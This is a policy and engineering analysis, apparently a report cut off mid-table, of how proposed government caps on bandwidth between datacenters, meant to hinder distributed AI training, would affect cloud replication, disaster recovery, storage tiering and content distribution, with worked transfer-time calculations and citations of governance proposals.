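# Commercial uses of datacenter interconnect that a link cap would constrain

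## What travels between datacenters and what a link cap would limit

Datacenter interconnect is the fiber and optical equipment that carries data between separate datacenters. Companies that rent out computing over the internet, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, depend on it for a large part of what they sell. It carries customers' backups, updates that keep two copies of a database in sync, films being sent to servers near viewers, and requests redirected from sites that are full or broken. AI governance researchers have proposed limiting how fast data may flow between groups of AI chips, because it is hard to train a very large model without connecting many chips. A link cap would apply this idea to whole sites, with a government limiting the rate or volume of data that may pass between them.

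A link cap on its own applies equally to training runs and backups. It therefore matters what cloud providers and their customers would lose at different cap levels, and whether an exemption could spare commercial uses without also letting training runs get around the cap. An exemption here is a rule that lets a named use exceed the cap or leaves its traffic uncounted.

### Regions, networks and five commercial uses

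A cloud provider groups its datacenters into regions, each covering one area, often around a single city. The provider designs each region to fail independently of the others, so a flood or power failure in Virginia leaves the Oregon region running. Datacenters within a region are usually no more than some tens of kilometres apart. A wide-area network (WAN) connects the regions over routes of hundreds or thousands of kilometres, on land and under the sea. Datacenter interconnect includes both the links within a region and the links between regions. Optical equipment at each end of a link turns data into light and sends many wavelengths down the same fiber, so a single pair of fibers can carry tens of terabits per second.

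Accelerators are GPUs, TPUs and similar chips built for the calculations AI models need. An AI site is a datacenter, or a separately networked part of one, that houses large numbers of accelerators. Operators wire these chips into pods, which are groups with very fast internal links and slower links to the rest of the site.

Five commercial uses account for the traffic at issue:

- Disaster recovery keeps a second site ready to take over when the first one fails.
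- Replication keeps copies of the same data at more than one site and updates them as the data changes.
- Content distribution puts films, software and web pages on servers near users; the copying from the source to those servers is cache fill.
- Inference failover sends requests for an AI model to another region when the first is down or full. (Inference is the running of a trained model, as opposed to its training.)
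- Storage tiering moves data between fast, costly storage and slow, cheap storage according to how often people use it, and the cheap tier may stand in another region.

Operators set two targets for disaster recovery, and both depend on link speed. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data, measured in time, an operator accepts losing. If a link cannot keep up with new data, a backlog builds at the primary site, and a disaster there destroys the backlog. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a service may be down, which can include the time to copy a large amount of data back.

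### Why anyone would cap the links

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it in parallel. Each copy processes its own batch of examples and computes a gradient, which contains one number for each parameter, indicating how that parameter should change. The copies average their gradients before the next step, so at every step they exchange messages about as large as the model itself.

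*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how much data training and serving would move for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. With 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, its gradient is roughly 810 GB. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod of 128 GPUs would have to send and receive about 131 GB per second. The same pod answering users' questions would take in around 85 KB of text per second, about 1.5 million times less. Copies of a model that serve users don't need to exchange data with one another, and their inputs and outputs are mostly text.

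A small experiment also supports the claim. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran training and inference on two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Training traffic between the machines averaged about 1 GB/s in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others, while text inference averaged around 10 KB/s. They stress that four GPUs are far from a production cluster, and their models were small. But the gap of roughly 100,000 times is large enough that the claim could hold even if the measurements are well off.

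Low-communication training methods, of which DiLoCo is the best-known family, narrow the gap because sites work separately for many steps and rarely exchange updates. Mostly for this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bandwidth limits only together with measures that count total computation directly.

Datacenters can also limit uploads to prevent theft, since the file that holds a trained model is large and a limit makes it slow to steal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures include such a limit. Scher and Thiergart explain that preventing theft and discouraging distributed training require different thresholds, because a ten-hour wait for gradients to cross a link may be enough to deter a developer from distributed training, but a model that a thief can copy in ten hours is not safe.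 Upload limits are still the closest existing measure to a link cap, since they tend to apply to a whole datacenter.

### The forms a cap can take

The effect of a link cap depends mostly on where it applies. A cap around each pod stops an operator from training a large model anywhere in the building, because the pods can't train together. A cap around the whole site allows that training, so a site with 100,000 accelerators can train any model that fits its own capacity, but it can't train jointly with another site. A cap on long-haul routes alone lets the datacenters in a region form a single training cluster, but it also lets their databases keep replicating across town, which matters a great deal commercially.

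A practical advantage of the site boundary is that there is less to watch. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices for inspecting traffic between an AI datacenter and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the datacenter's upfront cost, compared with roughly 0.2–1.5% for devices on its internal links. These devices copy traffic for a verifier but do not throttle it. The low figure also depends on AI datacenters sending out little traffic, and a general cloud site with many databases and backups presumably sends far more.

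A regulator must then choose between limiting rate and limiting volume. A limit of 1 Gbps (one billion bits per second) and a limit of 10.8 TB a day allow the same total, but under the daily limit a site could use its whole allowance by sending at 100 Gbps for a little over fourteen minutes. The daily limit suits commerce better, since restores and failovers come in bursts. It also suits low-communication training, which sends one large update after a long stretch without traffic. The choice of averaging period involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds and averaged over five minutes, and they acknowledge that a violator could fit an exchange between two samples. They therefore add a second alarm that goes off when volume reaches 2 GB in an hour, which they consider the more reliable of the two.

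Scher and Thiergart would also set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, based on a pod's claimed workload. Gradients have to travel both ways, while loading a model or making a nightly backup moves data almost entirely in one direction.

Finally, a cap may cover AI sites only or every datacenter. The narrow version is enough if inspectors know where the accelerators are, because a cap on everything that leaves an AI site applies wherever the traffic is going. The argument for the broad version is that inspectors may not know. The narrow version exempts storage and databases if they are on a separate network, but in many cloud datacenters they share buildings and links with accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute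 (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its parties would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with unrelated hardware, so that inspectors can check more easily what the chips are doing. According to its commentary, this may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

### The published proposals

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who called it a Fixed Set, meaning a small set of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with more chips. In that version, the manufacturer builds in the restriction. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulators would set the limit on bandwidth or cluster size, chipmakers would have to produce hardware that complies with it, and datacenters would need certification. They say that changing the facility, for instance by requiring slow cables or physically separate pods, would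 be quicker than changing the chips.

Scher and Thiergart divided the 131 GB/s of conventional training by 10,000, on the rough assumption that exchanging data less often and compressing it could each save a factor of 100. This gave 13.1 MB/s as the bandwidth a determined violator would need. Their illustrative cap of 1 Mbps (125 KB/s) per pod in each direction is about a hundredth of that, and about one and a half times the 85 KB/s that text requires. They say a real limit would need the developers' own data. At 1 Mbps, a pod would take about 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B into memory, so they would let each pod exceed the cap and run at full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

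In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin arrived at a similar order of magnitude, 1–10 Mbps between nodes (a node is a server or rack that works as one unit). They suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mbps. Their monitoring software flagged ordinary training and a simple DiLoCo run. Text, image and video generation stayed below the threshold, though image generation came close at about 700 KB/s. They acknowledge that the machines' owner could easily falsify the readings, because the monitor runs on those same machines.

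The loosest cap comes from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for a system that nobody has yet built or attacked. It allows each pod (one rack of 72 GPUs) 1 Gbps in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. That is at least double the brief's estimate of the heaviest image-laden traffic a pod could plausibly serve. Lucid Computing attributes the supporting estimates to a research tool based on Anthropic's Claude, so they deserve an independent check before anyone relies on them.

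Lucid Computing's allowance per GPU is nearly 1,800 times Scher and Thiergart's (about 14 Mbps against 8 kbps). Part of the gap arises because Scher and Thiergart assumed compact text and a 2024 model on 2024 hardware, while Lucid Computing assumed pictures, protocol overhead and a faster rack. Lucid Computing's design also relies less on the cap. Scher and Thiergart wanted bandwidth alone to slow training a hundredfold, whereas Lucid Computing adds a router that sends requests to pods at random and keeps pods too small to hold the training state of a model ten times the size of today's largest.

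MIRI's draft treaty also uses a bandwidth figure, 25 Gbit/s, in its definition of a "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner networks them to work together. Parties must house every such cluster in a declared and monitored facility, and they may not connect small unmonitored sets of chips to form one. MIRI chose a figure above the speed of internet connections outside datacenters so that ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. The clause does not cap the bandwidth between a cloud provider's declared datacenters.

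| Proposal | Boundary | Figure | Status | Sum over a site of 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Pod of 128 GPUs | 1 Mbps each way | Illustrative calculation | 0.8 Gbps |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Node | 1–10 Mbps | Software prototype on four GPUs | 1.4–14 Gbps, at 72 GPUs per node |
| Lucid Computing | Rack of 72 GPUs | 1 Gbps each way | Design only | 1.4 Tbps |
| Scher and colleagues | Networked set of chips | Over 25 Gbit/s counts as one cluster | Draft treaty clause, not a cap | Does not apply |

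The three proposals that cap traffic all limit links inside a site. None sets a figure for the connection between datacenters, so applying them there is an extrapolation. The last column of the table extrapolates crudely by adding up the pod allowances for a site of 100,000 GPUs. The arithmetic and the site size are assumptions, not part of any proposal. The sum is only a rough guide to scale, because a site that may pool its allowance can give all of it to a single transfer, which no pod could do under the original designs, and its pods may exchange data with one another at any speed. The literature is also small and comes from a small group of people. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote two of the four works in the table and supervised a third.

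### Bandwidth in existing law

US law has used bandwidth as a reporting threshold. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Providers could build any number of these clusters as long as they reported them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

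As Ansari describes them, none of the other rules in his survey limits traffic between sites. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the UK relies on voluntary testing, and US export controls restrict chips by their performance. The survey covers only AI rules in these three jurisdictions and leaves out telecommunications law, so a cap could exist in other laws or jurisdictions.

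Export controls show the risk of basing a link cap on the rated speed of equipment. US officials at first treated the speed of a chip's connections as a chokepoint. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they overrated it, because manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips with a "configurable" speed that the buyer adjusts afterwards. A link cap based on rated speed would invite the same evasion, which is a reason to measure traffic instead. Limits on chip connections are still under discussion, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the features that could make a chip secure enough to export.

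### Units and three illustrative caps

Link speeds are measured in bits per second, and stored data is measured in bytes of eight bits each. A link that runs at 1 Gbps all day moves 0.125 GB × 86,400 seconds, or 10.8 TB. At 1 Tbps it moves 10.8 PB. Real links carry somewhat less useful data because addressing, encryption and retransmission use some of the capacity.

No proposal gives a figure for links between sites, so the calculations below use three levels chosen for this report: 1 Gbps, 100 Gbps and 10 Tbps. Each level applies to the combined bandwidth of all links leaving a site, counted separately in each direction. 1 Gbps is close to the total for a very large site under Scher and Thiergart's pod limit, and 10 Tbps is about seven times the total under Lucid Computing's. The revoked US reporting rule also used 100 Gbps, but it concerned the network inside a cluster, so the two figures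 aren't comparable.

| Cap per site | Data per day | Time to move 1 PB | Time to move one 810 GB gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 10.8 TB | 93 days | 1.8 hours |
| 100 Gbps | 1.08 PB | 22 hours | 65 seconds |
| 10 Tbps | 108 PB | 13 minutes | 0.65 seconds |

The last column shows the time to send the full gradient of Llama 3.1 405B once, without compression. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, so two sites under the lowest cap would spend over a thousand times as long on each exchange as on the computation. Under the middle cap, the exchange takes about ten times as long as the step, a large slowdown that a patient developer could reduce. At 10 Tbps, the exchange adds about a tenth to the step time, so two sites could train a model of that size together by the ordinary method with little slowdown. The 10 Tbps cap is in the set because any commercial use it still constrains would be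 constrained by almost any cap a regulator might choose.

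## The case for heavy losses in data replication and disaster recovery

Of the five commercial uses, replication and disaster recovery probably have the most to lose from a cap that covers every datacenter, including those without accelerators. Cloud operators do not appear to have argued this in public, perhaps because link caps have stayed mostly in research papers. This section therefore reconstructs their case from engineering papers, company blogs and product terms, which were written to explain or advertise the operators' networks rather than to respond to a proposed cap. The strongest version of the case is that operators copy enormous volumes of data between sites all day, so a cap below that rate would leave the distant copies further out of date every day. After a disaster, copying a large site's data back under the cap could take months or years.

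### Synchronous and asynchronous copies

*Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) describes the service that copies data between Google's sites for Google's own products and its cloud customers. It gives three reasons for moving data. First, any drive can fail, and a natural disaster or a severed cable can take out a whole area, so Google wants copies that are far apart. Second, users get faster responses from data stored near them. Third, Google moves files out of crowded clusters (large groups of machines in one place) to use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Only the first reason concerns disasters, so a figure for all of Google's copying overstates what disaster recovery needs.

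An operator can keep a distant copy up to date in two ways. With synchronous replication, the database sends each change to the second site and waits for an acknowledgement before telling the user that the change has gone through. A disaster at the primary site then loses no confirmed changes, so the recovery point objective (RPO) can be zero. However, each write has to wait for a round trip between the sites. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so a second site 100 km away adds at least 1 ms to every write, and one 4,000 km away adds at least 40 ms. A transaction that needs several writes in sequence incurs this delay for each one, so operators tend to keep synchronous copies fairly close together.

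With asynchronous replication, the database confirms the change immediately and sends it to the second site afterwards. Distance no longer slows the user down, but some recent changes are always unsent, so the RPO can't be zero. Amazon, for example, sells an option for its S3 storage service that is designed to copy 99.99% of new files to another region within 15 minutes, which means an RPO of about 15 minutes for nearly all of the data.

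A synchronous system can't accept changes faster than the link can carry them, so under a cap users would immediately notice slow or rejected writes. An asynchronous system would keep accepting changes at full speed while unsent data piled up at the primary site, and customers might not notice until they needed the other copy.

### When the backlog never clears

The bandwidth that replication needs over the long run is simple to state:

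steady need = rate of new data × number of remote copies

New data here includes every change to old data, measured after compression. If the need N is larger than the cap C, the backlog after a time t is (N − C) × t. If the operator sends changes in the order they were made, the remote copies lag by t × (1 − C/N). Both grow without limit, so the operator will eventually miss any RPO it has promised.

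A hypothetical site that produces 10 TB of new data a day and keeps copies at two other sites needs to send 20 TB a day, or about 1.85 Gbps. Under a 1 Gbps cap it could send only 10.8 TB a day, so its backlog would grow by 9.2 TB a day. After a month, 276 TB would be waiting and the remote copies would be about two weeks old. After a year, they would be more than five months old. A cloud site may hold the data of thousands of companies, so 10 TB a day is a small amount for one.

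A cap slightly above the steady need also causes trouble, because the operator needs spare capacity to clear a backlog. If replication takes up 90% of the cap and a cable fault stops it for a day, catching up takes nine days. Operators therefore want a lot of headroom, and traffic growth uses it up. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) reports that traffic on Google's wide-area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 58% a year. At that pace, a cap set at ten times today's traffic would bind in five years. Part of the growth comes from AI, including the joint use of several campuses that a cap would be meant to prevent, but the paper doesn't give the split.

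Customers at the same site share its cap. If 10,000 customers (an assumed number) split a 100 Gbps cap equally, each gets 10 Mbps, enough for about 108 GB of new data a day. Many small businesses would never reach that, but a hospital group that stores scans or a company that keeps video could easily exceed it.

### Recovery after a site is gone

The recovery time objective (RTO) puts a different kind of demand on the link, because meeting it depends on how quickly an operator can move all of its data. Suppose the hardware at a site holding 100 PB is destroyed, and the operator has to load the data from backups elsewhere into a replacement site. The 100 PB is an illustrative round number and does not describe any particular datacenter.

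| Cap per site | Most a site can restore in 4 hours | Time to restore 100 PB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 1.8 TB | 25 years |
| 100 Gbps | 180 TB | 93 days |
| 10 Tbps | 18 PB | 22 hours |

These are minimum times because they assume that the transfer uses the link's full capacity throughout. *Reexamining Paradigms of End-to-End Data Movement* (2025), which draws on production transfers across continents, describes a persistent gap between a link's capacity and the speed applications achieve. Storage, host computers, software and security measures all slow transfers, at 10 Gbps as well as at 100 Gbps and above. Disks and servers might well limit a restore more than the 10 Tbps cap would, but the 1 Gbps cap would almost certainly be the bottleneck.

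The slow end of the table has a precedent. When Google introduced an appliance that customers could fill with data and ship, Fortune (2017) reported that a customer with 10 PB could need between three and 34 years to send it to the cloud over a network. Sending 10 PB in three years requires a little under 1 Gbps. The lowest cap would thus give an entire datacenter roughly the connection that made shipping disks attractive to a single large customer in 2017.

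Reading from several backup sites at once doesn't get around the cap, because the cap also limits what the replacement site may receive. Spreading the recovery over many replacement sites does help. If 20 sites each take 5 PB at a 100 Gbps cap, they finish in under five days, compared with 93 days for a single site. But the operator must have scattered the backups across about as many sites beforehand, because the senders are capped too, and its services must be able to run split across sites.

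A warm standby, a second site with running servers and a nearly current copy of the data, avoids most of the problem. When the primary site fails, the operator redirects users to the standby. Hardly any bulk data has to move then, and any data the primary site had not sent is out of reach anyway. An operator with a warm standby could meet an RTO of minutes even under the 1 Gbps cap, provided that replication had kept up until the failure. The operator avoids a huge transfer after the disaster, but has to replicate data steadily beforehand and pay for servers that may stand idle for years.

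The standby is then the only copy, unless the operator had more. To protect against another disaster, the operator has to copy the full 100 PB to a new partner site, which takes 93 days at 100 Gbps, while replication of new data competes for the same link. Under a cap in this range, a service can easily survive one disaster but is then vulnerable to another for three months. An emergency permit might shorten that period, if a regulator could issue one safely.

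### How much the operators move

The largest public figure is for Google's Effingo system, which moved an average of 1.2 exabytes (1,200 PB) a day. It comes from a report by The Register, excerpted in Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day?* (2024), that drew on a Google paper presented at that year's SIGCOMM networking conference. The average rate was about 14 TB per second, or about 111 Tbps in the units of a link cap. ESnet, the network that connects the US national laboratories, carried 1.77 exabytes in all of 2024, which Effingo would move in about a day and a half.

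Effingo copies files between clusters that may be in the same region or even on the same campus, so the 111 Tbps is not a measurement of traffic between regions. GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024), a repost of a Network World article, describes a service with dozens of clusters across several continents and more than 10,000 users. Neither that article nor Nawrot and Morton's account gives the share of bytes that crosses the wide-area network, which largely determines what the figure means for a cap.

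We can still work out what share of the copying could leave its region under each cap. Koley and Singh count 43 Google Cloud regions. If each region were one capped site, then at 100 Gbps they could together send 4.3 Tbps, or 3.9% of Effingo's traffic. More than 96% of the copying would therefore have to stay inside a region to fit under that cap, which seems unlikely for a service whose planners worry about the cost of subsea cables. At 1 Gbps, the regions could send only 0.04% of the traffic. At 10 Tbps, they could send 430 Tbps, nearly four times the total, so on average the copying would fit even if all of it left its region. The busiest regions could still hit the limit, since traffic is surely uneven and the traffic figure is two years old.

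This calculation depends on what counts as a site. If each region contained three separately capped sites, the 100 Gbps allowance would triple to about 12% of Effingo's traffic, but copies between neighbouring sites would then also count against it. Effingo is also only one of the services on Google's network, and the databases' own replication may add to the traffic it carries.

Google's more recent publications describe growth but give no total. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google merged its two earlier wide-area networks, B2 and B4, into one because cloud and AI workloads had outgrown the old designs. The merger matters for a link cap mainly because backups and AI traffic now share a network, so a regulator could not spare Google's commercial copying by capping one network and not the other.

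Meta also cites replication as a source of growing traffic between its datacenters. Facebook's *Building Express Backbone* (2017) attributed rising demand partly to the copying of rich content between datacenters, when the company was adding a second long-haul network to the one it had used for ten years. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) describes both networks: the classic backbone links datacenters to the places where Meta hands traffic to other carriers, and the Express Backbone links datacenters to one another. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability*, by Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, reports unprecedented growth in the Express Backbone's traffic and capacity. In a talk summarised in @Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, Meta engineers said they had expected AI traffic to stay mostly inside datacenters, but that replication, the need for fresh data, the difficulty of placing data and chips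 together, and inference across regions raised traffic by 30–50%. Much of that is AI traffic but not joint training, so a cap would restrict it even though it isn't the cap's target.

Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* gives more than 4 petabits per second (4,000 Tbps) of wide-area capacity and over 60 AI regions. Spread evenly, that is about 67 Tbps per region, so even the 10 Tbps cap would make most of that capacity unusable. It is unclear how much of the lost capacity Microsoft would need, since the figure measures capacity rather than traffic, and operators build in spare capacity for cable faults and future growth. Amazon does not appear to publish a comparable total for either traffic or capacity.

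*Inter-Datacenter Bulk Transfers*, a survey from around 2020 by Luo, Yu and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 5–15% of the traffic between datacenters is user-facing, such as interactive searches. The rest passes between applications, tolerates some delay and uses whatever bandwidth the urgent traffic leaves over. Single transfers typically run from tens of terabytes to petabytes. At 1 Gbps, a 50 TB transfer takes 4.6 days, while the survey mentions search indexes that operators synchronise every 24 hours. It also distinguishes soft deadlines, after which a delivery gradually loses value, from hard ones, after which it is useless. An operator under a cap could miss soft deadlines for a while but would have to drop some transfers with hard ones.

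An older study, *A First Look at Inter-Data Center Traffic Characteristics via Yahoo! Datasets* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2011), tried to measure the traffic from outside the applications. It analysed one day of sampled traffic records from a border router at each of five Yahoo datacenters, in Dallas, Washington, Palo Alto, Hong Kong and the UK. Yahoo had scrambled the internet addresses, so the researchers used the services and traffic routes associated with each address to infer which ones belonged to Yahoo, then checked the results with Yahoo's operators. They separated traffic that rose and fell with users' activity from background traffic such as backups and search indexing.

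At the three US sites, background work dominated the flows between datacenters and showed no clear daily pattern. In Hong Kong and the UK, traffic between datacenters closely followed users' requests, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.97. A tight cap would presumably have delayed mostly background work in Dallas, but users' email in Hong Kong. These patterns are based on the number of flows, not bytes. A flow can be a short message or a huge file, so they don't show what share of bandwidth backups used. The records also cover less than 21 hours of a single day, 15 years ago, so they are better evidence that sites differ than of how much bandwidth any site needs today.

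### Legal duties and the fire in Daejeon

Some customers may be legally required to keep distant copies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its Article 12 requires them to have backup systems and recovery procedures, and to set recovery time and recovery point objectives according to how critical each function is. It explicitly requires a distant site only for central securities depositories, the institutions that keep the records of who owns which shares and bonds. Each must have a secondary processing site far enough from its primary site to have a distinct risk profile, so that one event doesn't disable both.

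The US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2003, after the attacks of September 11 had disabled both primary and backup sites in lower Manhattan. Under it, the core clearing and settlement organisations should aim to recover within two hours, from backup sites that don't depend on the same power, water, transport and telecommunications as their primary sites. The agencies chose not to set a minimum distance between the two.

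A two-hour target rules out large restores under a low cap. In two hours a site can receive 0.9 TB at 1 Gbps and 90 TB at 100 Gbps, so in practice these institutions would need a warm standby. Keeping one current might take little bandwidth, because financial records are small. A system that records 100 million transactions a day at 10 KB each (both figures assumed) produces 1 TB a day, or about 93 Mbps per remote copy. That fits under even the 1 Gbps cap if the records get priority over other traffic. The legal argument against any cap is therefore weaker than it looks, but it is a good reason to let operators decide which traffic gets priority. The argument is stronger for a bank that rents space in a shared cloud site, where it would share the 1 Gbps with other customers.

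A fire at a South Korean government datacenter shows how much data can be at risk without a copy at another site. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon took hundreds of government systems offline. It destroyed G-Drive, a shared drive that held about 858 TB of civil servants' work files. The government had no off-site copy, and officials said the drive was too large to back up.

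South Korea had no link cap, so the fire is evidence of the harm from having no remote copy, not of a cap's effects. The volume, 858 TB, was also modest for a cloud provider. A first copy would take 19 hours at 100 Gbps and 79 days at 1 Gbps. Assuming 1% of the files changed each day, keeping the copy current would take 8.6 TB a day, which just fits under the 1 Gbps cap if nothing else uses the link. But G-Drive was one of hundreds of systems in the datacenter. Officials already considered backing it up too much trouble, and they are unlikely to have been more willing if the backup had used most of the site's allowance.

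### What operators could do instead

Under a cap, operators would first drop or delay the copies that matter least, whereas the case so far assumes they would keep copying as they do now. Effingo already ranks its transfers. According to The Register, it puts disaster recovery for a database in active use ahead of moving data out of a cluster due for maintenance in a week. Nawrot and Morton say the exact location of rarely used data "is not that important". A Google employee quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024) lists search ranking signals, web and media indexes and perhaps people's photos among the things Effingo carries. Google could rebuild an index by crawling the web again, at great expense, but it could not recreate the photos. If irreplaceable data makes up a small part of the 1.2 exabytes, it might stay protected even under a severe cap, and the losses would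 mostly be slower services and wasted hardware. Nobody outside Google seems to know how large that part is.

In many backup systems, the largest saving comes from copying the full data once and then sending only the changes. For the 100 PB site with one remote copy, 1 Gbps is enough if about 0.01% of the data changes per day, and 100 Gbps is enough up to about 1%. The 10 Tbps cap could carry the whole site every day. An archive may well change by less than 0.01% a day, but a site where users upload video or machines write logs could exceed 1%, and a newly uploaded film must be sent in full. This method also makes recovery slower and more fragile, since the operator must apply a series of changes to the original copy, and one damaged change can spoil those after it. It doesn't reduce the data sent for the first copy or a full restore.

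Compression helps less evenly. Logs, text and database records might shrink to a third of their size (an assumed ratio), while films and photos are already compressed and hardly shrink. Encrypted data doesn't compress either, so the operator has to compress before encrypting. Effingo compares checksums of encrypted contents, so at least some of its files are already encrypted when it copies them. The public figures also don't show how much compression operators already use, and only compression beyond that would reduce their traffic further.

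Operators could also keep fewer copies, or arrange the copying better. Luo and colleagues cite a figure of up to 91% for the share of some large providers' traffic that goes from one site to several. Google's copying system, Effingo, reduces traffic on undersea cables by sending a file from the US to Europe once and making the other European copies from there. Under a cap on each site, this relieves the American sender but uses the European site's allowance to pass the file along. Three remote copies still require three transmissions in total. Relaying helps when some sites have spare allowance, but it makes a copy depend on an additional site. Google generally tries to avoid that dependence, and one of Effingo's design rules is that a copy between two clusters should not rely on a third.

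Off-peak scheduling has a firmer limit, because it can't reduce the total data sent each day. An operator can hold a bulk transfer until night, or keep the data at an intermediate site until the next link is free, which requires extra storage there. Either method helps only a site whose peak traffic exceeds the cap but whose average doesn't. Operators have already captured some of this gain. Effingo is designed to use bandwidth smoothly rather than transfer data as fast as possible, and Meta's engineers list scheduled bulk transfers among the ways they have held down traffic. Waiting until night also means accepting an RPO of most of a day.

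For very large restores, shipping drives by truck would be faster than using a capped link, provided that the cap covers only links. Suppose an operator puts 100 PB on 3,334 drives of 30 TB each. At 250 MB per second, filling a drive takes about 33 hours and reading it back takes as long. With all drives working in parallel and two days on the road, the data arrives in just under five days, equivalent to a link of about 2 Tbps. These assumptions are optimistic, as few sites could attach thousands of drives at once, but even a month would be far better than the 93 days needed at 100 Gbps. Operators would therefore be unlikely to wait the 25 years that a restore would take under the lowest cap. However, trucks can't keep a copy current, because the data is days old on arrival. A company that now loses at most 15 minutes of orders in a disaster would lose several days' worth if it relied on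 trucks.

Copies at nearby sites are the best remaining substitute if the regulator caps only long-haul routes. Operators already have very fast links within a region. In an older post, Microsoft put the bandwidth between datacenters in a single region at up to 1.6 petabits per second, which would move 100 PB in less than ten minutes if the storage could keep up. A second site 50 km away allows synchronous replication with half a millisecond of delay, and would have saved the files in Daejeon. But that site may not survive an earthquake, a hurricane or the failure of a regional power grid, and a securities depository might find that it doesn't meet DORA's requirement of a distinct risk profile. An operator could partly address this by keeping copies of everything nearby and sending only the most important data far away, but most customers' files would then be protected against fires and not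 against regional disasters. Nearby copies don't help under a cap on each site, because a copy sent across town would use as much of the allowance as one sent across an ocean.

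## Storage tiering and content distribution under a cap

Operators have more control over traffic from storage tiering and content distribution than over traffic from backups, which must be stored far away to survive a regional disaster. They choose where to keep old files and which servers hold a film before anyone watches it, and good placement can remove most of the traffic between sites. It helps much less with content made for one person and with large datasets sent to rented accelerators.

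### Hot, warm and cold data

Storage tiering works because people soon stop opening most files. Operators keep "hot" data, which is read frequently, on fast hardware, often in several copies. Warm data gets fewer requests and can sit on slower, fuller disks. Cold data is rarely read and may be on tape, where retrieval can take hours. Companies define these tiers differently. Dropbox's "cold" files must still open almost at once, so Facebook would call them warm.

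Muralidhar, Lloyd and colleagues (2014), in *f4*, studied nine kinds of user files at Facebook and found that files less than a day old received over 100 times as many requests as year-old ones. Le (2019), in *How we optimized Magic Pocket for cold storage*, reports a similar pattern at Dropbox, where data uploaded in the past day accounts for over 40% of retrievals and data uploaded in the past year for over 90%.

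An operator therefore has a reason to move cold data out of a crowded or expensive region to one with cheaper land and power. The distance adds a fraction of a second to each read, which hardly matters for a file nobody has opened in two years. Each byte crosses the link once when the operator moves it to the remote tier, and again whenever someone reads it.

Suppose a site produces 10 TB of new data a day and eventually demotes 80% of it to a remote tier. Suppose also that this tier holds 100 PB and customers read 5% of it a year. Demotion then takes about 0.74 Gbps, and retrieval takes another 1.27 Gbps on average in the other direction. Retrieval would exceed a 1 Gbps cap, while both would fit easily under a 100 Gbps cap. Demotion is also easy to postpone. Le says Dropbox can pause it at any time without affecting users, though a long pause would presumably fill the more expensive tier.

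Cold data may not travel much between regions. *Hyperscale Archive/Cold Data Landscape* (Prewitt and Joshi, 2024) describes Microsoft Azure's archive storage, which holds exabytes of data on at least three clusters within a single region, in racks of solid-state drives, disks and tape. Data can therefore move to a cheaper medium without leaving the region. A cap on long-haul routes would not affect such moves, but a cap on each site might if the clusters are in different datacenters.

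Rebalancing, which spreads data evenly as an operator adds and retires hardware, can also stay local. *ACOS* (Baron, Bousquet et al., 2026) describes the system that stores several exabytes for iCloud, Apple TV and other Apple services. Apple builds it in units of about 500 PiB of raw capacity (roughly 563 PB) and moves data between units only within the same region. Emptying a full unit over a 100 Gbps link would take about 17 months, so an operator under a cap would have good reason to keep these moves within a region too.

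### Files split across several regions

Some operators spread each file over several regions to save disk space, which makes them more dependent on the links. They use erasure coding, which splits a file into fragments and calculates extra ones, so that a subset of the fragments is enough to rebuild the file. In the simplest version, the operator cuts a file into halves and computes a parity fragment that records where their bits differ. Any two of the three fragments are enough to rebuild the file. Storing one fragment in each of three regions takes 1.5 times the file's size, compared with twice its size for full copies in two regions, and both arrangements survive the loss of a region.

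*Giza* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system, which Microsoft built across 11 datacenters on three continents. The designs at Facebook, Dropbox and Apple save similar amounts of disk space but differ greatly in how much they use the links.

| System | Disk used per byte stored, before and after | Share of a file that crosses regions in an ordinary read |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's f4 | 2.8, then 2.1 | Almost none |
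| Dropbox's cold tier | 2, then 1.5 (multiplied by the copying inside each region) | At least half |
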